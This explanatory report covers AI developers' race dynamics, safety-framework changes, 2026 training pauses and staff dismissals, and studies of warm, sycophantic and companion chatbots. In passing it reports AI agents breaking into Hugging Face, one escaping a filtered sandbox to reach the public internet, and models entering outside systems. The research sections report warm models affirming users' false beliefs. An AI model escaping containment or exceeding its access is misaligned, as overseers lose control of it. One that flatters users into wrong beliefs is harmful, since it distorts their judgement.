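Unsafe moves exposed the winner of the race, but not the loser, to the risk of a setback that wiped out all the winner's earnings from the race. The more often the winner had chosen unsafe development, the higher this risk was, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

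These rules make a small amount of unsafe development very profitable. Suppose a race lasts ten rounds and the maximum risk of a setback is 60%. If both players always choose safe development, they tie and get 60 units each. If one player makes a single unsafe move, that player wins by half a step, runs a 6% risk of a setback and can expect about 105 units, while the other gets less than 10. A player who sees a rival make an unsafe move can restore the tie by making one too.

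The researchers registered their two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose unsafe development about 56% of the time after the first round. They also predicted that a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would affect how often that player chose unsafe development, but it made no significant difference. A third group, added later with a maximum risk of 10%, chose unsafe development more often, at 64%.

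The better-known results come from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players. A player was more likely to choose unsafe development if the rival had just done so. For players who had just played safe themselves, the rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds by about 1.8 (a coefficient of about 0.61), enough to raise a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development to 65%. The researchers had planned in advance to use a type of statistical model that allows for some pairs being less careful than others throughout. In that type of model, the coefficient was only 0.28 and narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057).

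The evidence on falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This result was barely significant when the analysis adjusted for the player's first move (p = 0.048), and not significant without that adjustment (p = 0.113). In simpler versions of the analysis, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction, but also not significant. The paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, therefore claims more than the data support.

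The game shows how people can take risks without having any particular taste for them. It can't show that competition causes this, because every player had a rival and there was no comparison group without one. Players may also have copied their rivals' unsafe moves simply because doing so was often the obvious way to avoid losing the prize.

Companies differ from these players in several ways. In the game, a setback hurt only the winner, whereas a faulty chatbot can hurt people who had no part in the race. Players also saw each of their rival's moves and the rival's accumulated risk. A developer can see when a rival releases a chatbot, but it usually can't see how many people tested it or for how long, so it may respond to safety shortcuts that it only assumes the rival has taken. A company also has to consider lawyers, regulators and its reputation, unlike a volunteer in a 20-minute experiment.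 *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reported a version of the game with language models as players, but the seven models played very differently from each other and could recall the rules but fail to track the race.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI introduced its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. They originally allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its safeguards reduced the risk to "medium" or below, whatever its competitors did. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

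The clause requires OpenAI to first confirm that the risks have changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. OpenAI must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

One reasonable argument for such a clause is that OpenAI protects fewer people by withholding a dangerous ability if criminals can already get it from another company's model. The conditions also prevent OpenAI from becoming less careful than the rival it is responding to. But the clause lets the least careful developer influence how careful OpenAI has to be, and OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met. This is close to the copying in the experiment, except that OpenAI has promised to copy only part of the way.

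Anthropic changed its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. It had previously agreed to pause development if it discovered certain abilities in its models, but "dialed back that language", according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay development if it is leading the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

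Anthropic argued that a careful developer that stopped alone would let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic has long used the same argument to justify building frontier models at all, but here it used it to weaken a specific promise. A promise to wait only while ahead also fits the formal race model, in which a leader can take precautions that a close follower can't.

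Both changes support the view that competition erodes safety rules. They don't show a company cutting its tests after falling behind, because a company may change a promise long before it changes its conduct. Anthropic was hardly trailing in early 2026 either. Two months after it weakened its promise to pause, it held back Mythos, one of the most capable models in the world, even though its new policy made such a delay easier to avoid.

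### The delays of August and September 2026

OpenAI stopped or delayed work on its most capable models several times in three months. It described the first steps in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Reinforcement learning, listed in the table, is a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

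| Date | What OpenAI stopped or delayed | What continued | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Some runs resumed under tighter controls | OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| 7 August | Internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules | Work on Astra that did | OpenAI couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities |
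| 18 August (announced) | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned training run | Smaller training runs and tests | Safeguards had to keep ahead of the models' abilities |
| 25 September (announced) | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | ChatGPT and services for developers | An agent in training had reached the public internet |
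| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Earlier models stayed available | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" |

OpenAI's framework required part of the August delay. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework committed the company to pausing development once a model reached the critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI acted before it was certain that Astra had reached that threshold. Neither of its August statements mentions the clause about rivals, even though Anthropic already had a powerful hacking model. In this case, the pause rule OpenAI had written years earlier seems to have influenced the company more than the exception about rivals it added later.

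OpenAI said that the new security rules had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company that cared only about speed would have used that computing power for training or for paying customers.

The September pause began with a failure in the new precautions. An agent was practising searches on a stored copy of the web and was not supposed to have live internet access. On 20 September it found a gap in OpenAI's filters and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI had relied on the agent being unable to do this. The company stopped that training run and later extended the pause to its other most capable models. It said it would lift the pause only after confirming that the gap was closed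 and doing more red teaming.

OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra, announced on 28 September, is better evidence than the August and September pauses against the claim that competition always overrides safety. Those pauses followed accidents or a threshold written in advance, whereas OpenAI withheld this model because of how it behaved. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The timing may have helped OpenAI's image, but the company still postponed the release.

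Competition may even have encouraged some of this caution, because developers compete for researchers as well as customers. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, who had defended its faster testing of o3 in 2025. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that more researchers would have left without the August pause. If he is right, OpenAI had a commercial reason to slow down. That reason would weaken if researchers became less worried or easier to replace.

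On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic said that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Soon afterwards, it temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training after its models had entered outside systems during tests, according to the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

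Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the changes a good first step but told Fortune (2026) that serious preventative controls "still seem to be missing". His criticism would apply to any pause that a developer doesn't use to find and fix problems.

Comparable safety pauses at Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are harder to find. Google's new flagship was overdue in August 2026, but a model can be late for reasons other than caution. Government orders caused other delays that year, including those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, so those delays are weak evidence of what a company would choose to do under competitive pressure.

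### Whether rivals gained ground

OpenAI didn't visibly lose customers because of the August pause. It released GPT-6 Astra within weeks, and by 11 September demand was so high that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200 plan. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, attributed this to a shortage of computing power. OpenAI added two more GPT-6 models later that month. Anthropic also released Mythos 5.1 in September, but only to selected organisations, so it wasn't competing for ordinary users.

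SpaceXAI and Meta were months behind the frontier in July, so neither could have caught up during a two-week pause. Anthropic was much closer, but it was slowing some of its own work too. The delays therefore don't show what would happen if one developer stopped while an equally capable rival continued at full speed.

Any loss from the pause could take longer to appear, because the models people used in September were mostly the result of earlier research, while the largest training run that OpenAI postponed in August was meant to produce later ones. Even if a rival's next model were better, it would be hard to separate the effect of the pause from differences in talent, money and computing power. So far, the evidence suggests that a leading company can pause briefly without serious harm to its position, but it doesn't show how much harm a long pause would do.

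The companies also face pressure from investors. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios reported that some Anthropic investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down his warnings about AI. Another investor considered the warnings credible. A pause could reassure investors who fear an accident, but it could also alarm those who fear losing the lead.

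### Developers that really were behind

Google's reaction to ChatGPT is the clearest case of a developer loosening its checks after falling behind. Google had held back an earlier chatbot as too risky, but after ChatGPT's release it issued its "code red" and proposed faster reviews. It then released Bard even though two reviewers had recommended against it. The timing fits the claim well, and employees at the time linked the faster pace to ChatGPT. But Google disputed parts of this account, and it limited Bard's first release.

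SpaceXAI's case is weaker evidence that developers cut safety when they fall behind. The company was behind the leaders when it released Grok 4.5, allegedly without the required transparency report, but nobody has shown that being behind was the reason. Companies near the front have skipped safety reports too, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1.

Several Chinese developers, by contrast, added safety steps in 2026 while they were behind the best American models. Their government was also moving toward stronger safety measures. Being behind evidently doesn't force a developer to cut safety if other pressures are strong enough.

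For each release, a better study would compare how far the developer was behind the leader with the testing time, the staff involved and the faults left unfixed. Developers don't publish enough about their tests for anyone to do this properly.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

News broke on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI brought in to examine it. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

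OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). Eight days later, it called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations, but it didn't disclose the specific reasons (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

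The researchers gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied leaking information to the press about how Astra worked. They said they didn't believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each also described a different situation:

- Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
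- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can follow their reasoning well enough to notice bad behaviour. He said that senior staff supported this work, that he had kept his managers informed and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material.
- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting and had failed to remove it when she asked. She had opened a sensitive message by accident, she said, and reported this within minutes.

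Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. All three feared that the dismissals would discourage other staff from raising concerns, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end its work with METR or limit what outside auditors could see.

Both sides may be sincere. OpenAI could have concluded that the three broke its rules, while they thought they were following the company's normal practice. This is more plausible because they wrote in their letter that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". But the three lost their jobs and have a reason to defend what they did, and OpenAI has a reason to present the matter as about trust rather than safety. Without the details, outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth. Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*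 that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

Neither account shows that OpenAI dismissed anyone because it was falling behind. The dispute is still relevant to the race because competition makes confidential information more valuable, while safety work often requires sharing it. Outside evaluators need to know how a developer trains and monitors its models, which rivals also want to know. A company that tightened its secrecy rules to protect its lead could weaken outside checks without intending to. In September, Altman had publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Whether OpenAI keeps this promise will be better evidence of its priorities than its statements about the dismissals.

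## Does human-like design harm the people who use it?

Critics of human-like design argue that it leads people to trust chatbots too much, depend on them and withdraw from other people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks, lists several false impressions a chatbot can create. It may seem to know its users, sound surer than it should, appear to care about them, or suggest that its maker is watching over the conversation. People who confide in a chatbot for these reasons may start to prefer its advice to their friends' advice and may be easier to manipulate.

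Defenders answer that a chatbot that converses in an ordinary way is easier to use and can comfort people who have nobody else to talk to. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note that chatbots are available at any hour and that people may tell them things they would hide from another person. They also cite earlier studies in which chatbots improved people's mood or reduced their loneliness in the short term. Many users also want human-like chatbots. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes, and 76% then said they would prefer an even more human-like chatbot.

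A chatbot can have some human-like traits without others. For example, it can be warm without claiming to have feelings. Researchers have tested a few of these traits in controlled experiments, mostly on models released in 2024, such as GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1. Current models are much more capable and are trained differently, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

### Warmth and wrong answers

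*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether making a model warmer makes it less accurate. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's answers with more empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings. The new answers were supposed to keep the same facts. The researchers then trained five models on them: Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o.

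Each original model and its warmer version answered the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warmer versions were wrong more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. An increase of that size would raise a 12% error rate to about 19%. Error rates rose by 8.6 points on medical questions and by 4.9 points on trivia. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages and seems to describe the worst cases.

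The gap widened to 11.9 points when the question included a sentence expressing sadness. Warm models were also more likely to accept a user's false belief. In one example, a user who was feeling down thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected the mistake, while the warm one offered sympathy and agreed.

Extra training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on a cold, concise version of the same conversations. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 percentage points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models gave shorter answers than the originals, but this explained little of the difference in error rates, which was still 7.0 points after the researchers adjusted for length.

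The warm models mostly kept their general abilities. Only Llama-8b got noticeably worse on a test of broad knowledge, and all five refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer that made its chatbot warmer and ran only standard tests of ability and refusals would therefore probably miss the problem.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested models, not people, so they didn't measure how many users would believe the wrong answers or act on them. How much accuracy a model loses when it is made warmer also seems to depend on the method. When the researchers instructed three models to be warm, without further training, accuracy fell less, and less consistently. Large developers use more elaborate training methods and may be able to reward warmth and accuracy together. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled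 therapists, but say it is an open question whether this would work.

### Agreement and judgement

A chatbot that agrees too readily can affect how its users treat other people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how often 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers endorsed what a user had done. The models did so 47% more often than human advisers on general requests for advice. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 Reddit posts in which, according to a vote by the forum's readers, the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

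They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, people imagined themselves in one of the forum's conflicts and read either a sycophantic answer or one that matched the forum readers' verdict. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some used a sycophantic version, and others used one the researchers had modified to be less agreeable.

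| Effect of sycophancy, on a scale of 1 to 7 | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising | −1.5 | −0.5 |

These are substantial effects for a single answer or a short conversation. But the experiments measured what people said they would do, and some may have apologised anyway once they had calmed down. In the second experiment, the researchers also asked for fairly minor and ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right. The first experiment gives better evidence that sycophancy leads people to wrong conclusions, because the readers had agreed on who was at fault.

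Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the answers in the first experiment sounded human or machine-like, and report that the harmful effects held regardless of style. A developer could therefore remove its chatbot's name, jokes and small talk without fixing this problem.

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. This supports the worry that a company would lose users to rivals if it made its chatbot less agreeable, though people who say they would use a chatbot again may not actually switch to it.

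### Friendliness and attachment

Longer trials have tested whether friendliness makes people attached to a chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B. They talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional and personal topics or British politics. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

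The five versions ranged from cold and formal to very friendly. To make them, the researchers identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user, then added or subtracted set amounts of it while the model was running. A setting of +1 gave the friendliest version, 0 the ordinary model and −1 the most distant one. The friendlier versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed a personal interest in the user.

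This table compares the two friendlier versions with the two more distant ones:

| Outcome | Difference on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found the chatbot | +7.4 |
| How helpful they found it | No significant difference |
| Feeling that it understood them | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |

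The friendlier versions became less appealing with time. People found them 11 points more engaging than the distant versions in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. But sadness at the end of conversations increased over the month, and did so faster with the friendlier versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this with research on addiction, which distinguishes liking something from wanting it.

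In one study, 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. A friendlier version led to one additional case of this pattern for every 23 users, compared with a distant version. The difference was one additional case for every 11 users when people who talked to a friendlier version about emotional topics were compared with people who talked to a distant one about politics.

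Kirk and colleagues call this pattern a signal of dependency, but it shows only whether people's ratings rose or fell over four weeks, which is far from enough to diagnose dependency. Much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot, so some may just have been sorry that the study was ending.

The researchers also measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, contact with other people and general wellbeing. On average, people who used a friendlier version for a month did no better or worse than those who used a distant one. The trial was large enough to rule out all but very small average effects. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations.

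Critics are right that friendliness makes people more attached to a chatbot, but the trial showed no sign that it makes the average adult unhappy within a month. The trial also gives defenders little support, because the attachment brought no lasting benefit. Friendlier versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month.

Attachment was strongest at a dose of about +0.5. People liked the friendliest version less, perhaps because its displays of emotion seemed excessive. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Models became friendlier each year, and the typical 2025 model corresponded to a dose of about +0.3. If companies keep making chatbots friendlier for as long as users respond well, they will tend to stop near the level that produces the most attachment. Companies that rely on ratings of single conversations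 may also overestimate how much people want a friendly chatbot, because friendliness appeals most at the start.

Kirk and colleagues tested memory separately by giving some versions of the chatbot access to the user's earlier conversations. Participants clearly noticed, but memory had little effect on how appealing they found the chatbot and none on their wellbeing. It made them slightly more likely, by 3 points, to see the chatbot as a friend.

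### Voice and time spent talking

OpenAI has acknowledged that a human-like voice could encourage emotional attachment in some users, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of the effects of voice, in which 981 people had to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers came from MIT and OpenAI, so the company helped study its own product.

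Researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. After allowing for how long people talked, they found that people who used either voice did slightly better than those who used text. They were less lonely, less emotionally dependent and less likely to use the chatbot compulsively. People who used the expressive voice were the least dependent. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), found that the expressive voice also reduced dependence more than text did among people who had scored high after the first week.

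But adjusting for time spent with the chatbot can hide part of a voice's effect, because the voices also changed how long people talked. Average use was 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive one, about 42% more than with text. If an expressive voice makes people talk longer, and talking longer makes them lonelier, the adjusted comparison would miss that harm.

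With text and with both voices, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent and seeing less of other people. However, participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT left people better or worse off.

Among heavy users, the advantages of voice over typing mostly disappeared. Those with the neutral voice saw less of other people and used the chatbot more compulsively than those who typed. The expressive voice did not have the worst results, which suggests that a human-like voice is not the main danger. The evidence that voice harms people is weak, though a voice clearly gets them to talk for longer.

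### Trust, persuasion and beliefs about AI

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether people trust a human-like chatbot more than they should. It included 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Schimmelpfennig did the work at Google, and the other authors were Google researchers. The researchers varied GPT-4o's presentation, such as a human name and icon, informal language and uneven response times. They also varied its sociability, including empathy, warmth and friendly questions.

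After a short chat about everyday subjects such as food, participants played a game with real incentives in which they chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. They entrusted almost exactly the same amount to the most human-like version as to the least human-like one, but they sent the most human-like version more messages.

The results differed between countries. Human-like design led Brazilian participants to report more trust in the chatbot and more willingness to use it again. Japanese participants who saw the human-like presentation without the added sociability reported less of both. These comparisons are tentative because each version had only about 100 users per country.

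A few minutes of talk about food are also a poor test of misplaced trust, which matters most when someone asks for medical or financial advice. The human-like version scored only 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale of human-likeness, and the difference was statistically clear in only three of the six countries. The experiment is good evidence that a name, an icon and a friendly manner don't automatically win people's trust, but weaker evidence about chatbots that resemble people much more closely. Sycophancy did increase trust in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, so a chatbot may gain more unearned trust by agreeing with its users than by looking or sounding human.

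There is good evidence that chatbots can influence opinions, but less evidence that human-like design is the reason. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments, content written by AI can influence people as effectively as content written by humans. They also describe a study in which people who used a chatbot to help them write shifted their own opinions toward those the chatbot suggested. A plain writing tool with no name or personality might have had the same effect. To isolate the effect of human-like design, researchers would have to give people the same arguments in a personal and an impersonal style.

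Friendliness seems to change what people believe about AI. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a friendlier version increased participants' belief that AI systems in general really are conscious or have feelings by 4.9 points out of 100. Most still thought AI systems were not conscious and had no feelings, and a single conversation had no significant effect. But small shifts among very large numbers of users could influence public debate about whether AI systems deserve rights.

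### Companion chatbots and loneliness

Companion chatbots combine many human-like traits, so they should show the benefits and harms of such design most clearly. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play word games. Both groups spent at least ten minutes a day on their task for 21 days, and 155 people finished the study.

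The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects they reported on their relationships. After one and two weeks, the Replika users wanted company and support more than the word-game players did, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the trial. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a fairly large average effect, of roughly 0.45 standard deviations, so it is better evidence against large harms or benefits than against small changes.

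People who wanted company at the start tended to see the chatbot as more human-like. Those who saw it that way were also more likely to say it had improved their relationships with friends and family, but their scores on a separate questionnaire about social health did not show this improvement. They may have noticed a real benefit that the questionnaire missed, or they may have given the chatbot credit because they liked it.

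Surveys of people who already use companion chatbots are less reassuring. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot with words like "friend" or "romantic partner". People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use it mainly for companionship, and people who used it mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing. This link was stronger among those who used the service intensively or told the chatbot a lot about themselves.

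Unhappy people may seek out companion chatbots, and chatbots may also make people unhappy. A survey taken at one time can't show whether one or both of these is happening. More intensive use of Character.AI was associated with higher wellbeing overall, but heavy users did worse in the trial by Fang and colleagues. Time spent with a chatbot therefore seems a poor sign of harm unless one also knows what the person uses it for.

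*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 conversations that adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated, excluding those that were only role-play. In 63% of them, the user showed at least one behaviour linked to emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly turning to the chatbot for support. There were signs of actual harm in 12 conversations (10.5%). People who donate their conversations may differ from other users, so these percentages can't be applied to everyone. Still, the gap between them suggests that most people who rely on a chatbot in this way do not come to visible harm.

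Dependence can also hurt people when a company changes or withdraws its product. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on the closure of the companion app Soulmate, after which some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

Some companion chatbots also seem to encourage attachment by appearing to need their users. Fang and colleagues cite research in which people who were emotionally dependent on Replika felt they had to look after its needs and emotions. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) describes features that could make a companion chatbot harder to leave, including anxious attachment to the user and the lack of any natural end to the relationship. Such work shows how a chatbot might manipulate someone's feelings, but only an experiment that added or removed these features could show how much difference they make.

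### Which traits matter most

Of all the traits, agreement has the clearest evidence against it:

| Trait | Evidence of harm | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Strong: distorts people's judgement of their own conduct | Measures intentions after brief use |
| Warmth | Fairly strong: more wrong answers, especially to sad users | No human users, and models from 2024 |
| Seeking a relationship, including claims of feeling | Moderate: more attachment, but no measured loss of wellbeing | Tests several traits together |
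| Voice | Weak: longer use, but mixed effects on wellbeing | No group without a chatbot |
| Memory | Weak: mostly no effect | Covers only four weeks |
| Name, icon and informal style | Weak: more messages, but no general rise in trust | Short chats about harmless subjects |

The traits are not fully independent. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to be warm also made it more sycophantic, so some of the harm that people attribute to warmth may come from sycophancy. The effect of claiming to have feelings is particularly hard to isolate. In the British trial, the versions that made such claims were also funnier and showed more interest in the user, and any of these traits could have produced the attachment.

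A company might not lose much by making its chatbot less friendly. Kirk and colleagues found that people came to like the distant versions more over a month and rated them just as helpful as the friendlier ones. But a new user choosing between two chatbots compares them on the first day, when the friendlier one has its largest advantage.

Human-like design isn't the only cause of dependence. Milton and colleagues asked 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25 whether they felt dependent on AI, and 74 said they did. Compared with the other participants, these 74 reported that the chatbot's validation of their thoughts and feelings had more influence on their use. But participants mostly described dependence as constant use, a desire for efficiency and handing over tasks they could do themselves. A chatbot with no personality could cause that kind of dependence if it were useful enough.

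### How many people are affected

Using a chatbot for emotional support is fairly common. In American surveys cited by Nguyen and colleagues, 10% of adults and 12% of teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice. In a survey before their trial, Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day. Most had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and 5% had used a chatbot designed for companionship. The design of the most popular general-purpose chatbots therefore probably affects more people than the design of companion chatbots.

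Strong attachment is much rarer. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. If that rate still held, about 1.8 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would show such signs.

The true number could be higher or lower. OpenAI has changed its models since it made the estimate, and new users may differ from earlier ones. Rare cases are also difficult to count accurately. A method that wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 would add 600,000 people to the total. But different people may show signs of attachment in different weeks, so the number over a year could be well above 1.8 million.

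The estimate also doesn't show how many of these people ChatGPT has harmed. Some may have been lonely already and found comfort in it. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed signs of an acute mental health crisis, such as psychosis or mania, which would be about 840,000 people at the same audience size. Many would presumably have been ill without ChatGPT. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem, though some research suggests that chatbots may reinforce delusions in people who are already vulnerable.

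The trials described above were too small to detect severe but rare harm, such as serious dependence in one user in 1,000. Among 1.2 billion users, that rate would produce 1.2 million cases. The British trial and the Replika trial also recruited only adults, but some of the lawsuits against chatbot companies concern teenagers.

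## One case in full: GPT-4o from launch to the courts

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. The "o" stood for "omni", because the model handled text, images and sound. In the demonstration it talked with OpenAI's staff in a lively, human-sounding voice, changed its tone when they asked and stopped when they interrupted. It answered speech in about a third of a second on average, roughly as fast as a person, compared with about three to five seconds for OpenAI's earlier voice feature. Altman posted one word that day, "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with his computer's operating system.

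Both complaints about the race apply to GPT-4o. Employees told reporters that OpenAI rushed the model's safety tests, and plaintiffs allege that its human-like design led vulnerable people to depend on it. OpenAI has admitted some of this and denies much of the rest, and the courts have decided little so far.

### A week of tests

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to hurry the tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. The article cited three people, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

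GPT-4o was the first big model that OpenAI tested under its Preparedness Framework. A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously on OpenAI's behalf, confirmed that the evaluations took place in a single week. He said this was enough time, but that the schedule had been "squeezed" and the team was rethinking how it worked.

He also described how the team had prepared. In April it agreed on a fallback plan with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and other leaders. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In the weeks before the launch, the team held practice runs and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results, that there would be little time to analyse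 them.

OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features at first to continue its safety work and would allow more time in future.

An OpenAI representative confirmed that the tests took a week, but people disagree about whether that was enough. Many of the employees who complained had expected the model to pass, and they objected mainly to the company treating its new safety rules as an afterthought. The tests covered catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so another month of them would not have shown whether lonely users became attached to the model. The newspaper did not report that a rival's plans had determined the launch date.

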